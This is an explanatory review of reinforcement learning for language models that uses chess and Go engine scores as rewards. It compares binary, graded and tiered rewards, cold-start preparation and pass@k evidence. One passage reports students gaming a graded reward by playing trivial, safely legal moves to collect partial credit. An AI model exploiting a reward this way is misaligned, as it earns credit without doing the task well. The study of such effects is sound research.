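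Other changes had smaller effects. Giving the model the record of the game's moves instead of the position, or giving it both, made little difference. Starting from the version of Qwen2.5-7B already trained to follow instructions gave consistently better results.

Rewarding a move's rank instead of its winning chance affected the course of training more than the final result. Qwen2.5-7B learned faster from ranks at first, while Llama3.1-8B did better with winning chances for most of its training. As printed, the formula for the rank reward gives 0 to the best move and 1 to the worst. This is probably a misprint, since the models improved, but anyone who repeats the experiment should reverse the formula.

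Hwang and colleagues also tried to improve the students' reasoning before reinforcement learning. They collected about 1,000 chess analyses from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on them. They then repeated the training with the graded reward. The students wrote longer and more orderly analyses, but their accuracy levelled off at about the same point, and Llama3.1-8B did worse than before.

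The new analyses still contained elementary errors. In one sample, Qwen2.5-7B placed White's king on e1 when it was on d1, and predicted that White's queen would capture on g2 from h5, which is an illegal move. There were only 1,000 training texts, and they included only summaries of o3's reasoning, so a larger or more detailed set might have helped more.

### Did the students lack chess knowledge?

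To find out why progress stopped, Hwang and colleagues gave two tests to the three models and their instruction-tuned versions. In the first, the model reads a position and one to five moves, then writes the resulting position in FEN. In the second, it picks the better of two moves, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Updating the board | Better of two moves |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 35.8% |
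| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-trained | 0.0% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-trained | 0.0% | 52.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.0% | 12.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B, instruction-trained | 0.0% | 52.4% |

The scores well below 50% probably come from answers in the wrong format, since the instruction-trained versions follow formats better and all score near chance. Hwang and colleagues infer from these results that the students lacked basic chess knowledge. They suggest that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens abilities a model already has, and that it works well in mathematics because pre-training covers so much of it.

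This is plausible, but the tests are weak evidence for it. Hwang and colleagues ran them on the models before any chess training, so the results don't show what a student knew when its progress stopped. The first test also probably counts one wrong character in the FEN line as failure. A model that could follow most of the pieces would then get the same 0% as one that could follow none.

The students were also small by current standards, and their training was short. The expert was trained on 15.3 billion Stockfish scores, each used more than twice, while a student received 153,600, about a hundred-thousandth as many. A larger model or a longer run might level off higher, but the experiment included neither.

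Zhang and colleagues found that the student is also limited by how widely it searches. They trained instruction-following versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100,000 positions. The prompt listed the moves the student could choose. If no rollout in a group contained the expert's best move, the trainer removed the moves already tried from the list and sampled a new group. It repeated this until the student chose the best move or reached the maximum number of rounds.

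With the same total number of rollouts, both students solved more puzzles this way than with ordinary GRPO. The smaller student also solved more than the larger one trained with ordinary GRPO. Neither had received extra chess instruction, so the earlier ceiling was partly due to good moves that the students never sampled. The accuracy figures are not directly comparable with the 25–30%, because Zhang and colleagues checked only one move per puzzle.

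Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, provide better evidence that knowledge matters. They started with the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B and did not give it a list of legal moves. At first, only 8% of its moves were legal. They fine-tuned it on 120 million tokens, mostly chess positions with the best move or a good sequence of moves, and then used reinforcement learning on about 16,000 tasks with eight rollouts each. In one type of task, the model chose a move and earned a reward based on that move's rank among the legal moves.

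| Measure | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 54% | 98% |
| Average rank of legal moves (1 is best, 0 is worst) | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Simple questions about the board | 59.3% | 82.3% |

The model size and the amount of reinforcement learning were similar to those in the study by Hwang and colleagues, but this student learned to play without a list of legal moves. This supports the idea that missing knowledge had held the earlier students back.

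The last row is evidence against the stronger claim that reinforcement learning cannot add such knowledge. Its questions, such as whether a king was in check or how many legal moves a piece had, were not among the reinforcement learning tasks. But one of those tasks was to list a piece's legal moves, so some of the improvement may come from closely related practice.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning on hard chess puzzles can lead a model to play correct moves it almost never played before, although it reinforces wrong moves too.

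### When do binary rewards work?

In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) trained a student with a binary reward from Stockfish and got good results. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a newer Alibaba model, on conversations about chess and then on selected games between language models. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the student for playing one of Stockfish's top moves, with smaller goals of using the right format and playing legally. In their evaluation, the top moves are the three with the highest win rates.

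When given a list of legal moves, the untrained model chose a top move 13.4% of the time, slightly less often than a program that picked moves at random (14.8%). Fine-tuning raised this to 23.4% and reinforcement learning to 40.2%. Without the list, reinforcement learning raised the share of top moves from 13.3% to 20.2% and the share of legal moves from 66.3% to 87.6%.

The final student solved 10.5% of 1,008 Lichess puzzles, where a puzzle again counted as solved only if every move was correct. Hwang and colleagues reported 25–30% for their students, but the puzzles, prompts and models all differed, so the gap doesn't show that the binary reward was worse.

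*Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also used a binary reward after fine-tuning. Its four-billion-parameter student model, C1, found the right first move in 40.9% of test puzzles after fine-tuning on about 39,000 puzzles with written explanations. Reinforcement learning with the binary reward raised this to 48.1%.

The formula for uninformative groups helps explain why binary rewards worked for these students and failed for two of the earlier ones. The table gives the share of groups of eight that would contain both successes and failures if every position were equally hard.

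| Student | Success rate per rollout | Useful groups |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among 30 legal moves, one accepted | 3.3% | 24% |
| Random choice, three top moves accepted | 14.8% | 72% |
| ChessArena student of Liu and colleagues, after fine-tuning | 23.4% | 88% |
| C1, after fine-tuning | 40.9% | 98% |

Real positions vary in difficulty, so the true shares are lower. But the table shows that preparing the student and accepting more than one move can each make a binary reward useful. It also suggests that a graded reward should help most when the student is weak, because eight wrong moves can still get different scores. This advantage shrinks as the student improves and fewer groups consist entirely of failures. None of these studies compared a binary reward with a graded reward for move quality on the same prepared student, so how much of the advantage remains is unknown.

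### Which kinds of graded reward help?

Tang and colleagues tried one reward that gave partial credit, and it did worse than the binary reward. A wrong move earned a fraction of the full reward if it started or ended on the same square as the correct move. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points with a fraction of 0.2 and fell by 1.6 points with a fraction of 0.5, while the binary reward raised it by 7.2 points.

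This doesn't contradict the result of Hwang and colleagues, because matching the best move's squares has little to do with how good a move is. If the best move sends the queen from d1 to h5, moving the queen from d1 to a square where the opponent can capture it earns partial credit, while an excellent knight move earns nothing. This kind of graded reward can steer the student towards bad moves.

Rewarding resemblance to the right answer may work better in other tasks than in chess, where a move that is one square away from the right one may lose the game. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) proposes such a reward for a task in which the model has to produce a particular sequence. The reward depends on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the output from the target. A sequence that is one edit away is nearly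 right.

The choice of measure for move quality can matter too. Zhang and colleagues compared three rewards from Stockfish: the chance of winning, the move's rank, and the expected score, which counts a draw as half a win. The expected score gave the best results on puzzles. A move that wins 40% of the time and otherwise draws has an expected score of 0.70, while a move that wins 45% of the time and otherwise loses has an expected score of only 0.45. A reward based on the chance of winning favours the second move.

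The expert output that Hwang and colleagues call a win probability behaves more like an expected score, because its formula gives 50% to an equal position. In Go, Ma and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a reward with separate levels for the best move, the next two and the rest of the top ten.

Some papers use "dense" for rewards given to each step of the reasoning, rather than for graded scores of the final answer. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a reward that scores each step by having the model continue from it several times. These continuations took 91% of all the tokens generated. With the same total number of tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way ended 14.3 percentage points below one trained with standard GRPO. The chess expert doesn't need these continuations because it scores one finished move at a time, and it is much smaller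 than the students.

Graded rewards for move quality have their own weakness, because they also reward mediocre moves. In one of their smaller experiments, Dionisopoulos and colleagues gave a student model less chess preparation and then trained it only to choose moves. The share of legal moves rose from 34% to 82%, but their average rank fell from 0.63 to 0.52. Trivial moves, such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board or shuffling a king or rook, rose from 4% of the student's moves to more than half.

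The average reward still doubled, from about 0.21 to 0.43, when illegal moves were scored as zero. A student that often plays illegal moves can safely earn part of the reward by choosing a trivial move that is almost certainly legal. A binary reward would reward such a move only when it was the accepted answer. Trivial moves were less common, at 12% to 25%, in the students with more preparation.

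## How did a general model reach professional strength at Go?

None of the chess studies compared binary and graded rewards on a model that already knew the game, but Ma and colleagues did so in Go. They fine-tuned a general language model on the Go engine KataGo's analyses of 10 million positions, then trained it using GRPO and a reward based on KataGo's ranking of moves. The resulting model, LoGos, chose one of KataGo's candidate moves in 88.6% of test positions, about as often as a network that imitates top human players. The fine-tuned model improved under every reward they tried, and it improved most under graded ones. Models without the fine-tuning never reached beginner level.

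### Go and KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid, and each tries to control more territory than the other. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a group. A player captures a group by occupying the last empty point beside it. Ma and colleagues put Go at about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess.

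KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, combines search with a neural network. *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street, describes a version that learned from scratch in 19 days on at most 28 GPUs. That version matched Facebook's ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation.

KataGo is much stronger than any person, although it still misreads some very complicated fights. In *go lives*, Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse about a 2026 match in which Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat KataGo two games to one. Shin had a head start worth about 18 points in each game, and KataGo ran with some of its settings for handicap games turned down.

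### Teaching the student Go before using rewards

The students were Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, without instruction training. They received each position as a list of the moves so far, such as "1.X-Q16 2.O-D16", with X for Black and O for White. They had to work out from this list which stones were on the board.

Ma and colleagues took their 10 million positions from more than 5 million games between professionals or top amateurs, and used a fixed template to turn KataGo's analysis of each position into a short text. Their example begins with White as the next player. It then lists C10, D10 and C9 as possible moves, each with a likely continuation and White's chance of winning, which is 52.4%, 51.8% and 51.5% respectively. It ends with C10 as the chosen move, followed by the player, the move and the win rate in a fixed format.

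The cold start mixed these templated texts with 100,000 human comments on Go positions and large collections of worked solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and general reasoning. The templated texts contained much knowledge about good moves, but always in the same rigid form. The worked solutions gave examples of long, free-form reasoning about other subjects.

After the cold start, the student could analyse a Go position in free prose if the prompt resembled those in the reasoning data. But it used its Go knowledge poorly in these analyses, and its accuracy on the benchmark was between 60% and 70%, about the level of a beginner.

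Reinforcement learning was meant to connect the two abilities. Under a new prompt, the student had to reason about the position and then state the next player, a move and that move's win rate. The student produced 16 rollouts per position, each up to 8,192 tokens long. Ma and colleagues set the weight of the KL penalty to only 0.0005, because good answers about Go differ so much from the text the reference model learned from.

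The training curves run to about 1,500 steps of 64 positions each, or some 96,000 positions and 1.5 million rollouts. That is about ten times as many rollouts as in the chess study by Hwang and colleagues, but the number of positions is less than 1% of the number KataGo had annotated. Almost all of the student's exposure to Go therefore came from the cold start.

### A reward in tiers

The reward depends mainly on where KataGo ranks the student's move. Two smaller terms depend on how much worse the move is than the best one and on how accurately the student estimates its win rate. Write w for KataGo's win rate for the chosen move, w* for its win rate for the best move and ŵ for the student's estimate. Let g = w* − w be the gap to the best move, and let e be the size of the student's error, the difference between ŵ and w. Both pass through the function

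f(x) = 10x / (1 + 10x)

which is 0 when x is 0 and rises towards 1. With win rates written as fractions, the constants that Ma and colleagues chose give these rewards:

| KataGo's rank for the move | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.1·f(e) |
| 2 or 3 | 0.8 − 0.1·f(e) − 0.2·f(g) |
| 4 to 10 | 0.6 − 0.1·f(e) − 0.2·f(g) |
| Outside the top 10, correct format | 0.1 |
| Wrong format | 0 |

Take the position from the template example, and suppose that KataGo also ranks another move sixth, with a win rate of 42.4%. Six rollouts might then earn the following:

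| Move | KataGo's win rate | Student's estimate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| C10, ranked 1 | 52.4% | 50.0% | 1 − 0.019 = 0.98 |
| D10, ranked 2 | 51.8% | 51.8% | 0.8 − 0 − 0.011 = 0.79 |
| C9, ranked 3 | 51.5% | 61.5% | 0.8 − 0.050 − 0.017 = 0.73 |
| Ranked 6 | 42.4% | 52.4% | 0.6 − 0.050 − 0.100 = 0.45 |
| Outside the top 10 | not used | any | 0.10 |
| Any move, no estimate | not used | none | 0 |

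KataGo's estimated win rate is only 0.6 percentage points higher for C10 than for D10, but the rewards differ by 0.19. Under the chess reward, which was the win rate itself, they would have differed by 0.006. The tiers clearly reward the student for finding the best move even when several moves are nearly as good. However, they also reward the student for matching KataGo's ranking when the gap is so small that a longer search might reverse it.

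The tiers also remove a weakness that appeared in chess, where a student could earn much of the reward by moving a piece safely back and forth. In Go, a harmless but pointless move earns 0.1 unless KataGo ranks it among the ten best. But the formula gives a terrible move the same 0.1, and it has no separate case for illegal moves.

The term for the win-rate estimate adds at most 0.1, which is too little to lift a move above one from a better tier, but it can decide the order within a tier. If the student's estimate had been ten points off for D10 and exact for C9, C9 would have scored higher. The function f is steepest near zero, so an error of five points lowers the score by 0.033 and an error of 40 points lowers it by only 0.08.

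This small term can also become the whole training signal. Once all 16 rollouts choose the best move, their rewards differ only because of the estimates, and GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which gives those differences full weight.

### How strong is LoGos?

Ma and colleagues tested their models on KataGo-Bench-1K, a set of 1,000 positions from games between players of various levels. An answer is correct if it matches any candidate move in KataGo's annotation. For comparison, they tested several general models and KataGo-HumanSL, a series of networks that imitate human players of different ranks. Go ranks run from 18 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 9 dan.

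| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6% |
| o1-mini | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% |
| KataGo-HumanSL, 18 kyu | 67.4% |
| KataGo-HumanSL, 1 dan | 79.7% |
| KataGo-HumanSL, 9 dan | 87.8% |
| LoGos, 7B | 88.1% |
| LoGos, 32B | 88.6% |

The benchmark is a lenient measure of agreement with the expert. KataGo's annotations contain up to ten moves per position, so an answer can count as correct even when KataGo prefers nine others. A random choice among about 250 legal moves would be right only about 4% of the time, but a simulated beginner gets two-thirds of the positions right. Only about 20 percentage points separate that beginner from a top player.

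With 1,000 positions, chance can easily move a score by two points, so the top three models in the table are effectively tied. The comparison also favours LoGos, because its training rewarded it for choosing KataGo's candidates, while the human-imitating networks learned human moves, including some outside those candidates. The benchmark doesn't measure how serious mistakes are, so a network imitating 9-dan players could agree with KataGo as often as LoGos does and still make fewer serious mistakes in the remaining 12% of positions.

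Ma and colleagues held a tournament among models of different levels and found a correlation of 0.92 between the models' Elo ratings and their benchmark scores. This supports using the benchmark to separate weak models from strong ones, but it is weak evidence that the benchmark can detect small differences among the strongest models, because the tournament covered such a wide range of strength.

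LoGos played matches only against programs: the three general models in the table, several KataGo-HumanSL networks, and Golaxy-GiantElephant, which Ma and colleagues consider about as strong as a mid-level professional. In one game against GiantElephant, LoGos held a large advantage for 160 moves, made several mistakes in the next 40 and lost. It is therefore fair to say that LoGos typically chooses moves at professional strength, but less clear that it plays whole games at that level.

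The rival general models all date from early 2025 or before, so the 34.3% doesn't show what current models can do. OpenAI's o4-mini, from April 2025, also did poorly in a later test. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) gave it 70 Go positions and asked for a move, a continuation and a win rate, without training it on Go. Their graded score, also based on KataGo, ran from 0 to 1, and the best of about 20 answers per position averaged only 0.31.

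The model did best in the opening, where one answer scored 0.915. On most boards with more than 100 stones, its answers scored close to 0.05, the credit for correct formatting alone. In one position with only four stones, it got their colours and coordinates wrong. Ananthula and Kumarappan conclude that its main difficulty was reading the board, since it knew plenty of Go vocabulary.

### Did learning Go weaken other skills?

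LoGos kept its general abilities. The 32B version beat both the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-32B and a version of the same model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning:

| Benchmark | LoGos 32B | Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-trained | Qwen2.5-32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 56.7% | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 96.5% | 95.2% | 94.5% |
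| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.9% | 29.9% | 36.5% |
| KOR-Bench (reasoning) | 74.8% | 58.1% | 70.0% |

The 7B version also did well on most tests, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 37.9%, slightly below the instruction-trained model's 39.9%.

These gains come from the general reasoning data, not from Go. Ma and colleagues trained models on the same reasoning data with between zero and 10 million Go examples, and found that the Go examples neither helped nor did much harm. Accuracy on MATH was 97.0% without Go examples and 97.4% with all 10 million, while accuracy on GPQA Diamond was 61.9% without them and 60.6% with all 10 million.

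This experiment covers only the cold start. Its models scored between 68% and 73% on AIME, well above the 56.7% of the finished LoGos 32B. The tests may have differed, or reinforcement learning on Go may have reduced the student's skill in mathematics.

### Which parts of the training mattered?

Removing the cold start reduced performance the most. Ma and colleagues applied GRPO directly to four models: the instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, and two Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. All four improved, but none reached the imitation beginner's 67.4%. The two trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning levelled off below the other two, so skill at long reasoning could not replace knowledge of Go.

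The form of the cold start mattered almost as much. When the 7B student first learned from the same positions with only the next move as the answer, it scored below 50% after reinforcement learning, compared with 88% when it first learned from the templated texts. Ma and colleagues conclude that structured, fairly natural text helps the student explore during reinforcement learning.

But the template also gives the model more of KataGo's analysis, with several moves and their continuations and win rates, while a bare label contains only one move. In chess, a network that learned the value of every move solved far more puzzles than one that learned only the best move, without writing any text. The Go experiment can't separate the benefit of the extra information from the benefit of the wording.

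Even a text with KataGo's top moves leaves out much of what the program has computed. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) tested this by connecting a 14-billion-parameter language model directly to KataGo, whose own parameters stayed fixed. The model that read KataGo's internal state predicted the moves of human players at two ranks with 48% and 50% accuracy, compared with 36% and 39% for a version that received KataGo's top moves as text. The task was to imitate people, so the result doesn't show that LoGos would play better this way, and such a model needs KataGo attached whenever it plays.

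A student trained on two passes through the Go data started reinforcement learning with a higher score than one trained on a single pass, but finished with a lower one. This may be because the extra pass made its answers less varied, which would leave GRPO fewer differences to learn from. Ma and colleagues kept the single pass, which also took less computation.

They then compared four rewards on the prepared student. One gave credit only for KataGo's best move, and another gave equal credit for any of the top three. A third used the tiers without the terms for the gap and the win-rate estimate, and the fourth was the full formula. The student learned under all four, but the two rewards without tiers led to lower final accuracy. The full formula ended slightly above the tiers alone, but the difference was not significant.

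This is better evidence for graded rewards than the chess studies, because the student already had a fair chance of finding a good move. It confirms that a binary reward can work after a cold start and suggests that a graded reward can help further. Most of the benefit seems to come from the tiers, and the win-rate estimate does little to improve the choice of moves.

However, the test may exaggerate the tiered reward's advantage. The benchmark accepts any of KataGo's candidate moves, and the tiered reward gives credit for the ten best. Rewarding only the best move does not train the student to prefer KataGo's fifth choice to its fiftieth, although the benchmark counts the fifth as correct. A test that accepted only the best move might have shown a smaller gap between the two rewards, or none.

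### Why did long games cause trouble?

LoGos became less accurate as games went on, while KataGo did not. KataGo receives the current board, but LoGos had to reconstruct it from a list that might contain 200 moves, including some whose stones had since been captured. Swapping two moves can produce a different position.

In the game LoGos lost to GiantElephant, for example, Black had just played at H8, and LoGos reasoned that it had to respond there. KataGo's choice was H16, on the other side of the board. Responding nearby is a common pattern in Go and easy to learn from a list of moves, but choosing H16 required comparing the value of different areas.

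Ma and colleagues fixed most of this by adding the board to the prompt as a grid of 361 numbers, with 1 for a black stone, −1 for a white stone and 0 for an empty point. A few lines of ordinary code produced the grid, so the language model no longer had to work out the position itself, which it did badly. They then repeated the cold start and the reinforcement learning, and the new student stayed accurate even after more than 200 moves.

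Precise reading of the board may still be a weakness. In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) tested whether a version of LoGos-7B could recognise atari, a move that threatens to capture an opposing group by leaving it with only one adjacent empty point. They built 1,000 pairs of positions that differed in the location of a single stone, so that the same move created atari in one position and threatened nothing in the other. The move led to an average win rate of 48.0% when it created atari and 4.6% when it did not.

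The model judged both positions correctly in only 14.6% of pairs. In 58.1% it identified an atari in both, a mistake a strong player would rarely make. It seems to have recognised the general look of a threatened group without counting the group's empty points.

The result doesn't directly apply to the original LoGos. Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned the model further on Go terms, comments and win rates, which changed its task from choosing a move to judging a given one. They also selected positions in which one stone makes a large difference. But such positions occur in real games, and a benchmark of ordinary positions would contain few of them.

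### What can a comparison with chess show?

It is tempting to set LoGos's 88% beside the 25–30% of the chess students and credit the difference to the reward or the cold start. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 3 to 8 billion parameters | 7 and 32 billion parameters |
| Preparation | none, or about 1,000 written analyses | 10 million annotated positions, human comments and general reasoning data |
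| Expert | a network that approximates Stockfish | KataGo with search |
| Graded reward | estimated chance of winning | tiers based on rank |
| Rollouts | 153,600 | about 1.5 million |
| Help in the prompt | list of legal moves | none |
| Test | every move of a puzzle's solution | any of KataGo's candidates, one move per position |

The Go and chess scores are not comparable because the chess test is much stricter. If an imitation of a beginner can score 67% in Go, the gap between 88% and 30% doesn't measure how much better one student plays than the other.

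Model size is probably not the main reason the Go and chess results differ, because Hwang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B, which did almost as well in Go as the 32B version. A stronger expert was not enough by itself, since the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B stayed below beginner level in Go without a cold start, even though KataGo supplied its rewards. In both games, unprepared students improved for a while and then stopped early, which fits the view that the chess students lacked basic knowledge.

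The Go study doesn't establish whether the same preparation would have raised the chess students to a similar level, or which part of it they needed. Ma and colleagues also didn't train a student on KataGo's raw win rates, so it is unclear whether the tiers are better than the simpler reward used in chess. A test would need to train two copies of the same prepared student, one on each reward, and score their moves by how much they worsen the player's position, so that it favours neither reward.

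## How much must the student know before scores help?

Students that began reinforcement learning with little knowledge of chess or Go improved for a while and then stopped improving. This may be because reinforcement learning teaches a model nothing new and only makes it give its existing good answers more often. If so, an expert's scores would help only with tasks the student can already do occasionally. Experiments from 2026 contradict the strongest version of this claim, but also show that the gains depend heavily on what the student learned beforehand.

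### What a model usually does and what it can do

Researchers test the claim by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the share of problems it solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1−p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems and the model solves each in 2% of attempts. Pass@1 is 2% and pass@256 is 99%. Training then raises the success rate on one problem to 60% and lowers it on the other to 0.01%. Pass@1 rises to 30%, but pass@256 falls to 51%, because the model will rarely solve the second problem even in 256 attempts.

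To reduce noise, researchers draw n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate how often a random selection of k answers would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 4 correct answers out of 16, pass@4 is 1 − 495/1,820, or 73%.

A high pass@k means little when random guesses often succeed. In a chess position with 30 legal moves and one accepted answer, random choice has a pass@16 of 42% and a pass@256 of almost 100%. On a yes-or-no question in biology, random choice has a pass@2 of 75%. The measure works better in mathematics and programming, or on chess puzzles that require several correct moves in a row. If a puzzle requires two such moves, random choice has a pass@16 of 1.8%.

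### The case for amplification

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with binary rewards in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and usually overtook them. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on competition mathematics.

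| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The original model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the original had also solved.

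Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original model's successes. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found that the original model was already likely to give the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems.

After supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, a 7-billion-parameter model beat its original version however many attempts each was allowed. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitation can teach a student new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning, which uses only the student's own rollouts, limits it to reasoning that pre-training made likely.

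The evidence is strong for the training studied, but that training was narrow. The experiment in the table ran 450 steps of 128 problems each, or about 29 passes through only 2,000 problems, and this repetition may explain some of the fall in pass@256. The KL penalty didn't preserve the student's range either. At a weight of 0.001, the value Hwang and colleagues used in their chess experiment, pass@1 was about the same as without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower.

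### What pre-training is worth in chess

This question is hard to study in general language models because nobody knows exactly what their pre-training text contained. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Jingyan Shen and colleagues avoided the problem by training chess models from scratch. The models came in ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and had the architecture of a language model with a vocabulary of 81 tokens for pieces, squares and special moves. They learned to predict the next move in human games from Lichess, drawn from a collection of 54 billion tokens.

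Supervised fine-tuning then used 33,000 puzzles with artificial reasoning. A pretrained 200-million-parameter model generated several possible continuations of each position, and a program joined them into one text, ending with the best one. This taught the models to write out lines of play, without any English, before choosing a move.

Finally, Shen and colleagues trained the models on about 62,000 puzzles using GRPO with groups of eight. They did this for 36 combinations of model size and starting point in pre-training, with four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

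The best predictor of the final result was pre-training loss. This is the average of −log p over the tokens of human games the model has not seen, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Shen and colleagues summarised the 36 runs in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − 20)

R is pass@1 on moderately hard puzzles, L is the pre-training loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pre-training tokens and C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, counted in arithmetic operations. The first term is the result after 10²⁰ operations. With the published constants it is roughly

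f(L) = 0.031 + 130 · exp(−12.85 · L)

After reinforcement learning, a model with a loss of 0.50 reaches a pass@1 of about 24%, and one with a loss of 0.55 reaches about 14%. A separate, looser fit gives about 10% and 6% for the same losses before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning more than doubles both results, but the weaker model ends only about four points above where the stronger one started.

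The second term describes how fast a model improves. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds a fixed number of percentage points, and this gain is larger for better-prepared models. Ten times as many pre-training tokens raised the gain by 1.6 to 1.9 points, and ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points, depending on which runs were included in the fit.

The formula predicted results to within about two percentage points for runs left out of the fit. When Shen and colleagues left out every run of the 680-million-parameter model, the typical error for that model rose to about five points. The formula also has no upper limit on the gains from reinforcement learning, so it can hold only until progress begins to level off.

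#### Dividing the computation

A developer with a fixed amount of computation has to divide it between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. The fitted formula gives a similar trend across model sizes, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. Results change little near the best split, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact shares.

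Pre-training comes first because a model that predicts moves badly receives few rewards to learn from. Once it plays reasonably well, training on more human games helps less, and it gains more from practising on puzzles.

This applies to pass@1. Pass@16 rose in the 20-million-parameter model, quickly at first and then slowly, but it stayed nearly flat in the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. Extra pre-training was often the better way to raise pass@16 in those models. These results agree with the pattern Yue and colleagues found in mathematics.

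#### Easy and hard puzzles

Shen and colleagues used a 50-million-parameter model to test whether reinforcement learning only strengthens the outputs a model already considers most probable. If it did, the new policy would be the old one with every probability raised to the same power and then rescaled. After 750 steps, the best single power accounted for only 17% of the difference between the two policies. Even a separate power for each position typically accounted for only about half.

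On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually among the model's three most probable moves before training, and training made it more likely. On hard puzzles, training more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three than it did on easy ones. But it also more often raised the probability of a wrong move the model already favoured, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. These gains and losses can offset each other, which helps explain why pass@16 hardly changed.

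A move with a probability below 5% can still turn up often enough to matter. At 4%, it appears in 28% of groups of eight attempts, and almost certainly at least once in 256. So the hard puzzles don't refute Yue and colleagues, who count an answer as within the original model's reach if it appears even once. Training can turn an unlikely move into the preferred one, which is a real improvement for a chess player who gets only one move.

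#### How far the results carry over

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the study in mathematics. They saved a 1-billion-parameter language model at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pre-training, mostly on mathematical text, and gave each version the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Again, the versions with lower loss reached higher scores and improved faster. All the versions had the same number of parameters, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of size.

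The chess reward was binary and required every move to match the puzzle's solution. No engine scored the moves during reinforcement learning. The study is therefore evidence about how prepared a model must be, but not about graded scores. A graded reward might help a less prepared model and so change the best split of computation.

### Building new methods from known steps

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) designed a task in which a program could check every step of a model's work. The task uses an artificial alphabet of 20 letters and rules that expand each letter into certain strings. For example, if c expands to "ae" and a expands to "bc", then "bae" contracts to "bc", which contracts to "a".

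A small model was pretrained on random chains of single expansions and contractions. During reinforcement learning, it received a long string and had to reduce it to the letter it came from. A correct final letter earned 1, even if some of the steps were invalid, and anything else earned 0. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, too few to write out every step of the harder problems. To solve those, the model needed shortcuts that never appeared in the pretraining text, such as going straight from "bae" to "a".

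The pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems on the two hardest of five levels, given 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single contractions after about 12,500.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a model to imitate its own successful rollouts. It improved faster at first but levelled off earlier, and many of its shortcuts were invalid. A successful rollout can contain a bad step that happened to do no harm, and imitation copies that step along with the rest. GRPO also uses the failures. Suppose n of the G rollouts in a group succeed, and a certain step occurs in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. GRPO makes the step more common if

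k⁺/n − k⁻/(G−n)

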